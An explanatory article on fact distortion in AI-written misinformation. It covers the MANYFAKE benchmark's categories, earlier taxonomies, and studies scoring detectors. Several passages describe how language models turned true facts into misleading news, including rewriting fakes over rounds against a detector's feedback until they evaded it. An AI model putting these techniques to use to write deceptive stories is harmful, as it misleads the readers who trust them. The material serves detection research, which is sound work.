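# Fact distortion in AI-generated misinformation: minor misrepresentation, fact mismatch and contextual fabrication

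## What fact distortion is and where the three categories come from

Fact distortion means making a false or misleading story out of true facts. The writer takes a real event and alters it, sets it in the wrong place or surrounds it with inventions. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) uses the term more narrowly, for cases where a person gives true facts to a large language model (a program such as ChatGPT that writes text on request) and the model turns them into a misleading news story. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in this narrower sense. It introduces MANYFAKE, a benchmark (a fixed set of test material) of 6,798 fake news articles, and divides fact distortion into three kinds.

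Minor misrepresentation is a small change to a factual detail of a true claim, such as a number, a name, a date or a negation. Fact mismatch pairs a true claim with a context that does not belong to it, making the combination misleading. Contextual fabrication invents background for a true claim, such as people, organisations or earlier events.

An imaginary piece of local news shows how they differ. On 4 March the Alden town council voted 7 to 2 to close the Mill Road bridge for eight months, after an inspection found corrosion in two of its twelve piers. Suppose that all of this is true. Each kind of distortion then needs only a sentence:

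- Minor misrepresentation: the council closed the bridge after an inspection found corrosion in ten of its twelve piers.
- Fact mismatch: the council closed the bridge, runs the story, and beside the closure it sets a true account of a fatal bridge collapse in another part of the country.
- Contextual fabrication: the council closed the bridge months after it dismissed an engineer for warning about the piers, though no such engineer ever existed.

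"Minor" describes the size of the edit. Swapping "two" for "ten" changes one word, yet it turns a precaution into a narrow escape.

All three sentences are mixed-truth text, which combines true statements with false or misleading ones. In wholly false text, both the central claim and its supporting details are invented. For example, a report that Alden's mayor had secretly sold the waterworks to a casino company would be wholly false if there were no sale and no company. A reader who looked up the sale would find nothing, but one who looked up the bridge closure would find the same council vote, date and eight months that the distorted story gives.

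Both sorts of text count as misinformation, which Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) define in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* as false or misleading information regardless of intent. The Council of Europe's *Tackling disinformation in the global media environment* gives a narrower definition from a 2017 report by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, in which misinformation is false information that people share without meaning harm, and disinformation is false information that they knowingly share to cause harm. The wider definition suits fact distortion better because the ten-pier story is false whether or not the person sharing it believes it. Under that definition, disinformation is the part of misinformation that people spread to deceive.

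### The five levels of MANYFAKE

Wang, Koneru and colleagues describe the making of an AI-written fake story as a series of choices on five levels.

1. Topic. There are eight. Three concern science and health (research in general, medical studies, and public health including COVID-19), and the other five are politics, world affairs, local news, entertainment, and technology including AI.
2. Falsity strategy. This is the way the untruth gets into the story, and fact distortion belongs here.
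3. Optimisation. A further request revises the first version in one of four ways. The revision adds invented references to authorities, adds examples and background, brings the style closer to ordinary journalism, or works in extra true statements.
4. Iteration. Either the model produces three revised versions and selects one, or it revises a single version between one and three times.
5. Finalisation. In the scheme, a human editor tidies the text before it goes out. In the benchmark a fixed set of cleaning rules stands in for the editor and leaves the story's facts as they are.

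The second level holds four strategies, and the three kinds of fact distortion bring the number of separate routes to six.

| Route | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | A topic, with no fact or context | A story of the model's own invention |
| False statement expansion | A false claim | An article that treats the claim as true |
| Style imitation | An existing news article | A new, false story in the same manner |
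| Minor misrepresentation | A true claim and its context | The same story with a detail changed |
| Fact mismatch | A true claim and the context of a different claim | One article that ties the two together |
| Contextual fabrication | A true claim and its context | The claim, with invented background around it |

Wang, Koneru and colleagues collected 2,000 true and 2,000 false claims from Snopes, an American fact-checking site, along with the text of the fact-checks. They excluded claims rated "mixture" or "unproven" so that each story would start from a claim that was fairly clearly true or false. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote most of the first versions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the style imitations, which needed web access. The researchers then trimmed the collection until every route had the same number of articles on each topic. This left 1,133 articles per route, with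 fact distortion making up exactly half of the benchmark.

The half is a design decision and does not measure how often people distort facts in this way. The four strategies come from observing a university competition in spring 2024, in which 110 people at Penn State used language models to write fake news. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?*, read the entrants' accounts of their methods and sorted them. They called one strategy "fact-driven distortion" and found it in 11.51% of the 252 stories, against 46.03% for false statement expansion. They did not divide it further. The 2026 benchmark added the three kinds, which have less evidence behind them than the strategy they belong to because nobody counted how many entrants changed a detail, how many shifted the context and how many invented a background.

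Competition entrants may also work differently from propagandists. Wang, Koneru and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect the strategies to be fairly universal, with the variation mostly in subject matter. That is plausible for something as simple as changing a number, but it has not been confirmed.

### Earlier ways of dividing the subject

The best-known older scheme is a list of seven types that Wardle published in February 2017. The types are satire, false connection (a headline that its article doesn't support), misleading content, false context, imposter content, manipulated content and fabricated content. Three of the seven have close counterparts in MANYFAKE.

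False context is genuine content presented in the wrong context. *Understanding Information disorder*, a guide that Wardle wrote for journalists at First Draft, gives the example of a 2015 photograph of Syrian refugees on the Greek island of Lesbos, which a Facebook user posted in 2018 as a picture of migrants heading for the United States. Fact mismatch is the equivalent for written claims. Manipulated content is genuine content that has been partly altered, such as the 2019 video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi that someone slowed down to make her seem drunk. Its nearest equivalent in text is minor misrepresentation. Fabricated content, which Wardle describes in *The Age of Information Disorder* as "100% fabricated", corresponds to wholly false text.

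Contextual fabrication has no obvious place on the list, although the guide contains an example of it. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, someone added a paragraph to an image of a real *Miami Herald* story so that it appeared to report threats against another school. First Draft classifies this as imposter content because the forgery used the newspaper's name. Wardle's types partly describe how content is disguised, and she designed them mainly for images and social media posts, so a scheme for the wording of news articles needs different categories.

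Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, proposed a scheme specifically for language models that classifies misinformation along five dimensions: type, domain, source, intent and errors. The errors are unsubstantiated content, total fabrication, outdated information, description ambiguity, incomplete fact and false context. Chen and Shu don't define these errors, which makes exact comparison difficult, though "false context" looks like fact mismatch and "total fabrication" like wholly false text. They also list a method called information manipulation, which turns a factual passage into a misleading one and is the closest forerunner of fact distortion as a whole.

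Two other schemes classify misinformation differently. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Lucas, Uchendu and colleagues, 2023) grades alterations to real news as minor, major or critical, according to how conspicuous they are. Its lowest grade resembles minor misrepresentation, but the grades don't show where in the story the falsehood lies. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes only between fabricating a story from a bare topic and rewriting a factual article into a misleading one. All three kinds of fact distortion would fall under rewriting.

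MANYFAKE adds a division by where the falsehood is located. Minor misrepresentation puts it in the claim itself, and contextual fabrication puts it in the surrounding context. In fact mismatch, no single statement may be false, since the Alden closure and the collapse elsewhere are both true and mislead only when presented together. Someone who checks the claim about the corroded piers against the inspection report will catch the minor misrepresentation but miss the other two.

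### Overlaps and gaps

The categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. A story that moves the Alden vote from 4 March to a day just after a bridge collapse in another town changes a date, which is minor misrepresentation, but it also puts a true event in a false setting. A sentence in which an invented engineer testifies to ten corroded piers contains both a wrong number and a made-up person.

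In MANYFAKE, the categories also overlap because of how the articles were made. About a quarter of the articles went through each of the four optimisation steps, regardless of their falsity strategy. Two of the steps add invented references to authorities or invented background details. Roughly half of the articles labelled minor misrepresentation therefore went through a step that adds the kind of invention that defines contextual fabrication. A third step inserts true statements. About a quarter of the stories that began as pure invention went through it, so some of them now mix true and false statements. An article's label records how it was made and is only a rough guide to what the finished text contains.

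Wang, Koneru and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They define falsity by the generation strategy and did not verify the articles claim by claim, so some may be only slightly distorted. They did have two researchers read 480 first versions, 80 from each route, and the two agreed on 93.5% of them. Of the 49 versions flagged, 17 corrected the falsehood the model was supposed to spread, 14 were refusals or pointed out that the story was fiction, and 18 contained news that the readers could not establish as true or false. After the team filtered out the first two groups, 96% of the sample passed.

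There seems to be no published test of whether human judges agree on MANYFAKE's three kinds, but a test of Wardle's seven types suggests that people who agree that a text misleads may well disagree about how it does so. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues (2026) had two specialists in cancer care label 400 Reddit posts about cancer. They measured agreement with kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The specialists reached 0.85 on whether a post contained misinformation, but only 0.30 on the type of misinformation. Part of the drop comes from the uneven spread of posts over the types, which lowers kappa, but Gwet's AC1, a measure less sensitive to this, still fell considerably, from 0.90 to 0.60.

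MANYFAKE's three categories do not cover omission or unsupported conclusions drawn from true facts. Suppose a story reports the vote, the date and the eight months but never mentions the inspection. Every sentence is true and the context is right, yet the council appears to have closed a sound bridge for no reason. Wardle would call this misleading content, and Chen and Shu's term is "incomplete fact". *RCMN* (Yi, 2026), a framework for analysing how public statements mislead, includes both omission and unsupported inference among its six mechanisms, along with fabrication or alteration, miscontextualisation, misattribution and exaggeration. One of Yi's examples is a post that gives accurate American poverty figures under two presidents and invites readers to credit one and blame the other, but leaves out the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes of those years. Unsupported inference,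 exaggeration and omission were among the prevalent mechanisms in Yi's collection of fact-checked statements. MANYFAKE therefore covers an important part of mixed-truth writing but misses some of the most common ways to mislead with facts.

### How to score a detector

A detector is any automatic system that labels a text as true or false, or as real or fake news. Three measures of its performance matter most for fact distortion.

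A detector's recall is the share of fake items it labels as fake, and its false positive rate is the share of real items it labels as fake. For example, if a detector is tested on ten fake articles and ten real ones, and it labels six of the fake articles and two of the real ones as fake, its recall is 60% and its false positive rate is 20%. Neither rate is enough on its own to judge a detector. One that labels everything as fake is useless despite its 100% recall, because its false positive rate is also 100%.

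Many detectors give each article a score, then use a cut-off to turn the score into a label. Suppose a high score means "probably true", three true articles score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector catches two of the three false articles and wrongly flags one true one. A cut-off of 0.85 catches all three false articles but wrongly flags two true ones. AUC-ROC doesn't require a cut-off. It is the chance that the detector ranks a random true article above a random false one. In this example, the true article scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 7/9, or about 78%. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect ranking would give 100%.

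Papers differ on which class they treat as positive. In their competition study, Wang, Zhang and colleagues use real news, so "recall" there means the share of real stories that a judge recognises as real, the reverse of the sense above. MANYFAKE contains only fake articles, so a detector's accuracy on it is the same as its recall, and a program that labelled every article fake would score 100%. There are no real articles from which to calculate a false positive rate.

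## Minor misrepresentation: changing small details of a true story

A short news report contains many factual statements, and minor misrepresentation changes one of them while the rest stay true. The sentence about the Alden bridge has nine: the date, the council, the decision to close, the vote count, the bridge, the length of the closure, the finding of corrosion, the number of corroded piers and the total number of piers. If one of the nine is false, a reader who checks three at random has a one in three chance of finding it. Each check that confirms a true statement makes the report look more reliable.

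Suppose the inspector also wrote that the corrosion could weaken the bridge within five years. The report can then illustrate every common kind of small change.

| Detail | True report | Altered report |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | closed for eight months | closed for eighteen months |
| Name | the Mill Road bridge | the Mill Lane bridge |
| Place | the town of Alden | the neighbouring town of Corley |
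| Date | 4 March | 4 May |
| Negation | voted to close the bridge | voted not to close the bridge |
| Source | the inspector found corrosion | a residents' group found corrosion |
| Certainty | could weaken the bridge | will weaken the bridge |

Changes of source and certainty are easy to overlook because they leave the described event the same and alter only how much a reader should believe the account. In *BharatGather*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) built a collection of true and false texts about Indian festivals, rallies and other mass gatherings. They produced some of the false texts by having a language model distort true reports, for example by removing words of uncertainty, raising numbers slightly, replacing exact dates with vague ones and shifting the blame.

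The harm a small change does depends on which detail it alters. If the Alden vote becomes 6 to 3, the report is false, but hardly anyone would act differently, because the bridge is still closed for the same reason and by a clear majority. If the length of the closure changes from eight months to eighteen, the stated reason is still true, but a shopkeeper on Mill Road might give up a lease they would have kept through the actual closure.

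Adding "not" to the council's decision reverses the story. The council now appears to have left a corroded bridge open, and the true details make it look worse, because the inspection suggests that the councillors knew of the danger and the 7 to 2 vote suggests that few of them cared. A reversal is also harder to keep consistent. If the article later describes the traffic diversion, it contradicts the altered decision, whereas a wrong vote count can appear in a long article without contradicting anything else in it.

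### True news rewritten over several rounds

In 2024 two research groups had language models alter true articles and then tested whether people or detection tools could detect the changes. The models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the experiments still help explain how small changes go undetected.

Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, started with 431 true NBC News items from the first half of March 2024, averaging about 41 words. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, turned each into a false version of the same story. A detector, also built on GPT-4o, rated how plausible the result was and explained what seemed implausible, and the writing model used that explanation to revise the item. The process ran for six rounds.

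The researchers let the model choose what to falsify. It often changed names, places and dates, and sometimes altered a single letter of a name, like a typo. It also invented events and details, and the false versions grew to an average of 53 words. The results therefore mix minor misrepresentation with some contextual fabrication.

Chen and colleagues tested detectors with and without retrieval, in which the model reads related articles found by a search before giving its score. One search covered 811,000 news articles from March 2024 and another used Google. Both excluded NBC News so that the detector could not just find the original article. The AUC-ROC scores for two of the five models were as follows.

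| Evidence available | GPT-4o, first round | GPT-4o, last round | Llama 3.1, first round | Llama 3.1, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 48.8% | 60.5% | 54.0% |
| News collection | 82.4% | 64.9% | 81.3% | 67.4% |
| Google search | 93.1% | 86.1% | 93.3% | 86.6% |

Without retrieval, the detectors did little better than guessing, even in the first round. The events happened after their training, so they could judge only whether a story sounded likely, and some true stories sounded unlikely. Retrieval helped a great deal, but it did not prevent the decline. The decline was steepest for GPT-4o with the news collection, the detector whose explanations had guided the rewriting.

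One example shows the limits of retrieved evidence. The true report said that Iran had held its first parliamentary election since the 2022 protests over mandatory hijab laws that followed Mahsa Amini's death. An early version moved the election to Saudi Arabia, and the detector gave it about 2 out of 10 because Saudi Arabia has no elected parliament. A later version kept Iran but blamed the protests on fuel prices, and scored 3.5. The fifth-round version scored 9.2, although it dated the election a day late and attributed the protests to a dispute over local council policies after a building collapse.

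The detector's written explanation for that last version did mention the wrong date and say that other reports did not give this cause for the protests. The explanation and the score came from separate requests to the model, so doubts in the explanation did not necessarily lower the score. The search used the headline and returned five articles, which would usually confirm that the event took place but might not cover the altered detail. A detector can easily treat agreement about the event as support for the whole story. Chen and colleagues found that retrieval raised the average score of true items from 7.8 to 9.3, but generally raised the scores of false items too.

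The necessary evidence was usually available. The researchers checked 100 last-round items using Google, with the labels hidden, and judged 99% correctly. The models were worse at using search results. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step before scoring raised its AUC-ROC from 84.7% to 86.2% when it had Google results, but gave no improvement when it had no evidence.

The closest later test of small changes is MANYFAKE. In that test, GPT-4o flagged fewer than 2% of the minor misrepresentation articles, while the newer Gemini 3 Flash, the best detector Wang and colleagues tried, flagged between 61% and 66%.

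### Articles with as few changes as possible

Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Deceptive Power of LLM-Generated Fake News*, used longer health articles from sites such as WebMD. For two of their eight groups of fake articles, they gave the model a real article and a changed answer to one question about it. The model then rewrote the article to support the new answer, changing as little else as possible. In one group the question could be about anything in the article, and in the other it was about a detail. Another method, which they designed themselves, changed the article's whole theme.

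Small changes proved hard to make. The researchers obtained 171 usable fakes from 1,360 real articles with the broad question, and only 114 with the question about a detail. The models tended to undo the change while smoothing out contradictions.

Two readers then judged ten articles from each group. They recognised 38% of the broad-question fakes and 31% of the detail fakes, but only 12.5% of those with a changed theme. This is evidence against the assumption that a smaller falsehood is always harder to notice. The readers also rated the theme-changing articles as more consistent, which suggests that an isolated change may be easier to notice because it conflicts with the text around it. But each figure is based on twenty judgements, so the gap between 38% and 12.5% is about five judgements.

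The changes were not always small. After seeing the originals, the readers scored each fake from 0, for a few altered details, to 1, for a new theme. The broad-question articles averaged 0.68. The detail articles averaged 0.44, which is still close to the score for changing part of the theme.

The results for automatic detectors are less informative about small changes. Sun and colleagues pooled every kind of fake, including articles by human writers, so the figures don't show how a detector did on the articles with the fewest changes. The most accurate detector, DualEmo, which uses the emotional tone of a text, labelled 84% of the test articles correctly. ChatGPT-3.5 labelled 59% correctly and had a recall of 41%.

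One true article in the study reported that drinking more water can reduce the risk of heart failure. The false version, produced with the theme-changing method, replaced "reduce" with "increase" and kept much of the remaining text and its style. The reviewers noticed that models often reversed an opinion in this way instead of changing a figure. Schuster and colleagues had earlier used negation to test classifiers that rely on writing style.

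### Why measures of similarity miss a wrong detail

A false report can share more words with a reliable account of the same event than a true report does, so similarity to that account is an unreliable test of accuracy. In the Alden story, the sentence "the council closed the bridge after an inspection found corrosion in two of its twelve piers" has sixteen words. Changing "two" to "ten" makes it false but leaves the other fifteen in place. A true paraphrase, "councillors shut the crossing because inspectors saw rust in two of the dozen supports", shares only five of its fourteen words with the original.

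Modern systems compare meaning as well as words. They turn each text or image into a vector, a long list of numbers, and score how similar two items are by how closely their vectors point in the same direction. Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, used image captions rather than news to test whether this score falls when a description gains a false detail. They took a short correct caption, such as "a dog", and a longer one with a plausible mistake, such as "a dog on a skateboard" for a picture with no skateboard, and counted how often the system scored the correct caption higher.

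CLIP, a widely used system for matching images with text, gave the correct caption the higher score in 34.0% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. In about two cases out of three, the false detail did not lower the score. When the detail was a relation between two things, as with the dog and the skateboard, CLIP's accuracy was only 27.8%.

Kargi and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training, which teaches it to match whole captions to whole images but gives it little direct practice in checking the parts of a caption. A score can then depend mostly on broad overlap, such as the presence of the right objects, and adding another plausible phrase may raise it. When the researchers also trained the system on individual phrases, each paired with a slightly altered false one, its accuracy rose to 76.4%. Its accuracy was 67.2% on captions with mistakes written by a different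 language model and 66.2% on a different collection of images.

A change to a news story usually replaces a detail instead of adding one, and comparing two texts differs from comparing a text with a picture. The explanation probably still applies, because a single similarity score for a whole article can hide a disagreement over one number. Similarity is useful for finding other reports of the Alden vote, but a person or a program still has to compare the number of piers in each report.

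In the *BharatGather* collection, Bramhecha and colleagues kept the altered false articles within 65% to 92% overlap with their sources and the true paraphrases within 60% to 90%, so similarity to the source would barely help distinguish the two groups. A classifier trained on the collection reached 96.1% accuracy, but most of the collection is ordinary claims and corrections from fact-checking sites, and the researchers do not report a separate result for the subtle alterations.

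### One false statement in a clinical note

Some of the most careful tests of detecting a single false detail come from medicine, because doctors can establish which statement is wrong. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or with one error, such as a wrong diagnosis, treatment or infectious organism. Most came from medical exam questions, and 488 were real hospital notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at detecting whether a text contained an error, was right 70% of the time. Two doctors who judged part of the test set scored 80% and 72%.

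In the hospital notes, every inserted error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. A careful reader could therefore suspect an error from the note alone, which is often impossible with a wrong number in a news story. Models still missed contradictions that doctors caught. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) gives the example of a recommendation that conflicted with earlier findings about the patient's circulation. OpenAI's o1-mini missed it, while GPT-4.1 detected it when given suitable examples of other errors.

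An accuracy figure can also hide a model's tendency to give the same answer every time. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) addresses this with pairs of notes that differ in one sentence. In one pair, the notes differ only in the bacterium named as the cause of an infection. The model sees each note separately and must flag the false one and clear the true one. A model that flags everything gets half of the notes right but none of the pairs. Random guessing gets both notes right in a quarter of the pairs (½ × ½).

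Thirteen of the fifteen models tested scored below random guessing. All were small to moderate-sized open models without special training for the task, so the result can't be generalized to the strongest commercial systems. The models often picked out the relevant sentence in both notes but gave both the same verdict because they could not tell which version was correct.

A larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026 measured how often models accept false statements. Doctors took real hospital discharge notes and added one invented recommendation to each. In an example from Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. Twenty models then had to identify any false medical information. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted the invented advice in 46.1% of cases, compared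 with 8.9% for health myths from Reddit. Across all the kinds of text in the study, GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements, and some small models accepted more than 60%.

The Mount Sinai researchers conclude that how a claim is written affects the models' responses more than whether it is correct. The comparison with Reddit can't establish this by itself, because the two sets contained different claims. Models may reject a familiar myth more easily than unfamiliar advice about milk, whatever the style. Better evidence is that models accepted more falsehoods when the claims stayed the same but the request added that a senior clinician had confirmed them.

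In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) used 300 invented patient cases, each with one fictitious detail. HealthDay gives the example of a blood test for "serum neurostatin", which does not exist. The models elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. A warning in the request cut the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. It seems that a model asked to help with a case often treats the details as given, but does so less often when warned.

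The added recommendations and fictitious tests are insertions, so they resemble contextual fabrication as much as minor misrepresentation. The paired notes are more like a news story with a changed detail.

### Errors, rounding and emphasis

A reporter who mistypes the Alden vote as 6 to 3 produces the same sentence as a propagandist who changes it on purpose. Honest documents contain plenty of such mistakes. Ben Abacha and colleagues cite an American survey in which one in five patients who had read a clinical note reported finding a mistake, and 40% of those patients thought it was serious. Showing that somebody meant to deceive therefore takes more evidence than a detector provides by finding a wrong detail.

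Rounding is harder to classify. Two piers out of twelve is about 17%, so "nearly a fifth of the piers" is defensible, while "a quarter" is not, and careful editors could disagree about figures in between. It helps to ask whether the rounded figure would lead a reader to a different decision, but the answer varies with the reader. For example, "most of a year" describes eight months well enough for a passing motorist, but not for the shopkeeper with the lease.

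Researchers run into the same difficulty when they make test material. Chen and colleagues read all 431 of their final rewrites and discarded 29, about 7%, because they contained no factual error that contradicted the original. Sun and colleagues asked two people to review 80 articles that an automatic check had rejected as too close to their sources. The reviewers found 23 of them confusing because they differed from the originals, but only slightly.

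Emphasis raises a different problem, because it can change without any false statement. The distortions in *BharatGather* include slightly stronger emotional language and replacing an exact date with a vague one. Each altered article received two or three distortions from a list of seven, so an article could in principle receive only those two. An Alden report with only these changes would say that the council "was forced to close the ailing bridge this spring". The report would be labelled false in the collection, and a detector that classified it as true would be marked wrong.

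## Fact mismatch: true statements in the wrong context

A fact-checker could confirm every sentence of the Alden story that reports the bridge closure alongside a fatal collapse elsewhere. Most readers would conclude that Alden had narrowly escaped the same disaster, but the story never compares the two bridges, and the one that fell may have been far older and far more corroded.

In fact mismatch, the falsehood lies in conclusions like this one, which readers draw for themselves. A writer can prompt them by borrowing context from another event, changing the order of events, or leaving out context that would have corrected the impression. MANYFAKE's definition covers only borrowed context, but false order and missing context mislead in much the same way, and researchers have tested each separately.

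### Conclusions that no sentence states

Readers usually add a cause, a sequence or a connection. *Skeptik* (2025), which describes a tool for spotting fallacies in news articles, cites a website that noted that silver certificates, a kind of American paper money, ended five months after President Kennedy's assassination. The website suggested, based only on the order of the two events, that the killing was perhaps a warning. *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (2026) describes a similar effect in graphics that show rising crop yields beside rising carbon dioxide emissions but leave out irrigation, fertiliser and better plant varieties, so that the emissions seem to explain the harvests.

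Language models also draw unsupported conclusions from true statements. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of truthful posts about real events. One set, about the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet near the start of the attack and later reported his death. The model concluded that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths. In posts about the 2014 siege of a Sydney café, a count of 13 people appeared near reports of hostages, and the model took it for the number of hostages.

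Hu and colleagues explain these errors with a theory of how people understand stories. Readers build a mental picture of an event that covers time, place, people, causes and goals. No reporter spells out every link, so readers have to fill the gaps with whatever fits. Errors arise when they treat a guess as something the newspaper reported. Psychologists call the deliberate use of true statements to mislead "paltering".

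*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) notes that people often infer a cause when events occur together or in succession, but that they can draw very different conclusions about cause and effect from the same data. Anyone who labels a true text as misleading therefore has to decide which interpretation to judge it by.

For each of 2,216 fact-checked messages, Yi recorded the conclusion a reader would probably draw and the conclusion the evidence supports. Among the 2,052 messages where the way of misleading was identified, 24.8% relied mainly on an unsupported inference, 17.6% on omission and 11.2% on a wrong context. Only 16.1% relied on fabrication or alteration. These shares describe the messages fact-checkers choose to examine, which may differ from what people usually read.

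Yi also asked five models to judge the messages from a short description, without the fact-check. Claude Fable 5's statement of the reader's likely conclusion fully matched the reference in 97% of cases. The model was much worse at naming how the message misled, though its macro-F1 of 0.52 was the best of the five. Macro-F1 is the average across all classes of F1, which is high only when both recall and precision (the share of flagged items that deserve the flag) are high. The gap makes sense because a model can work out what a message suggests from the wording alone but needs outside evidence to know whether the suggestion is right.

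### A context from another story

Wang and colleagues made their fact mismatch articles by pairing each true claim with a wrong context. A language model summarised the fact-check text behind every Snopes claim in the collection. Another program turned the summaries into vectors and searched for the one closest in meaning that belonged to a different claim. GPT-5 mini then wrote an article of roughly 450 to 650 words that tied the true claim to that context.

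Choosing the closest context makes the mismatch hard to spot. Readers would notice if an article combined the Alden bridge closure with a film star's divorce. But the closest match would more likely be another damaged bridge, and a report on one bridge often mentions others for good reasons.

The procedure doesn't guarantee that the finished article contains only true statements. A model that has to merge two stories may write that the fatal collapse prompted the Alden inspection, which is false and can be checked. If Snopes has examined several claims about one event, the closest "wrong" context could also be largely right. Wang and colleagues label all of these articles as fact mismatch, so their detection rates (about 2% for GPT-4o and 63% to 66% for Gemini 3 Flash) don't show how well a model recognises a misleading link that the article only implies.

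### Real photographs with wrong captions

Photographs raise the same problem, and researchers have studied it for longer. *NepOOC-M* (2026), a test set in Nepali and English, covers out-of-context images, which Wardle would class as false context. Software that looks for traces of editing doesn't catch these images, because they haven't been edited. Many of the test sets are built in a similar way to MANYFAKE. NewsCLIPpings (2021), for example, automatically pairs news photographs with captions that don't belong to them.

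Prasad and Chakravarthi (2026), in *MiD-VLM*, adapted a model that reads both images and text, and reached a high F1 score of 0.968 at telling authentic image-caption pairs from misleading ones. The score comes from the validation data, which researchers normally use to choose between versions of a model, so it may be somewhat higher than the model would get on new data. Prasad and Chakravarthi also trained the model to mark the misleading words in the caption, and they say this part needs more work.

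A high score can also come from a shortcut in the test material. *NepOOC-M* reports that the text alone was often enough to classify a pair, largely because of how the benchmark was built. *MultiCaption* (2026) reports another shortcut in COSMOS, a widely used collection of image captions. In COSMOS, 56% of contradictory caption pairs contain an expression of negation, so a detector could do fairly well by looking for such words without comparing the captions. *MultiCaption* leaves out claims with these expressions, and some models trained on it did poorly on COSMOS.

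Newer collections also include text written by language models. In *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) gathered 15,154 Chinese items, each with a picture and a text. All three reviewers had to approve an item before it was included. In one of the six categories, a machine-written report accompanies a real news photograph but misstates the place, time, quantity, cause or outcome. This category combines fact mismatch with minor misrepresentation, since the photograph is genuine and the text contains an error that a reader could check.

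### True events in a false order

Changing the order of true statements can mislead readers even when nothing is taken from another source. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) give the example of Amy, who left her partner Mike after he became violent and later went out with another man, John. If a writer puts the outing with John first, the same events suggest that it provoked Mike's violence, and the blame shifts to Amy.

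Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark called MontageLie from stories like this. The name refers to film montage, in which an editor creates a new meaning by rearranging real scenes. To measure how far a false version departs from the true order, they count inversions, which are pairs of events in the wrong order. The shuffle degree is the number of inversions divided by the number of pairs:

shuffle degree = inversions ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

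Here n is the number of events. The Alden story might have five:

1. An inspection finds corrosion.
2. The council votes to close the bridge.
3. The bridge closes.
4. A building firm offers to repair it.
5. The council hires the firm.

Five events form 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 pairs. Swapping the inspection and the vote inverts one pair, which gives a shuffle degree of 1/10, or 0.1. The council now seems to have decided on the closure first and looked for a reason afterwards. Moving the firm's offer to the beginning puts it ahead of the inspection, the vote and the closure, so it inverts three pairs and gives 0.3. This order could suggest that the firm was involved in the inspection. A complete reversal gives 1.

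MontageLie has four levels of difficulty. The shuffle degree is 0.80 to 0.90 in the easy versions, 0.55 to 0.65 in the medium, 0.30 to 0.40 in the hard and 0.05 to 0.15 in the extreme. The extreme versions are the hardest to catch because they stay closest to the true order. They can still distort the meaning as much as any other version, as the early vote in Alden shows.

The benchmark has 1,303 instances, 637 from book summaries and 666 from recaps of television episodes. Each contains a source text of about 4,200 words on average, a correct summary of about 260 words, and four false versions, one for each level. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the false versions. Two people read 200 of them and judged that, depending on the level, 96% to 100% had a different meaning from the correct summary and 98% to 100% kept the individual events intact.

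Each of the five texts also has a retelling that keeps its meaning but changes how it is told, for example by using a flashback. These retellings are an important control because honest journalists seldom write in chronological order. A report on Alden would normally begin with the vote and then go back to the inspection. A detector that flagged every departure from chronological order would flag much ordinary news, but the systems in the test gave similar scores to the correct summaries and their retellings.

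Zheng and colleagues gave each system the source and one of the texts, and asked how well the two agreed. Some systems compared the whole text with the source. Others checked it in pieces. FactScore, for example, uses claim decomposition, which splits a text into short statements that a model can check one at a time. The main systems had the following AUC-ROC scores.

| System | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
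|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, whole text | 68.8% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, whole text | 65.8% | 65.8% | 63.1% | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| AlignScore, by sentence | 56.5% | 56.9% | 56.8% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| FactScore, by statement | 50.9% | 51.1% | 50.2% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| DoveScore, by statement and order | 69.1% | 68.3% | 65.8% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

The best existing system, GPT-4o mini, averaged 64.2%, while FactScore scored close to chance. FactScore also ran on GPT-4o mini, so the difference of almost 14 points comes from the method. FactScore splits the text into separate statements and loses their order. Each statement is true on its own, so correct and false versions both receive high scores. AlignScore, which keeps whole sentences together, did a little better than FactScore. ROUGE, which measures shared wording, scored about 54%, as expected when two texts describe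 the same events in similar words.

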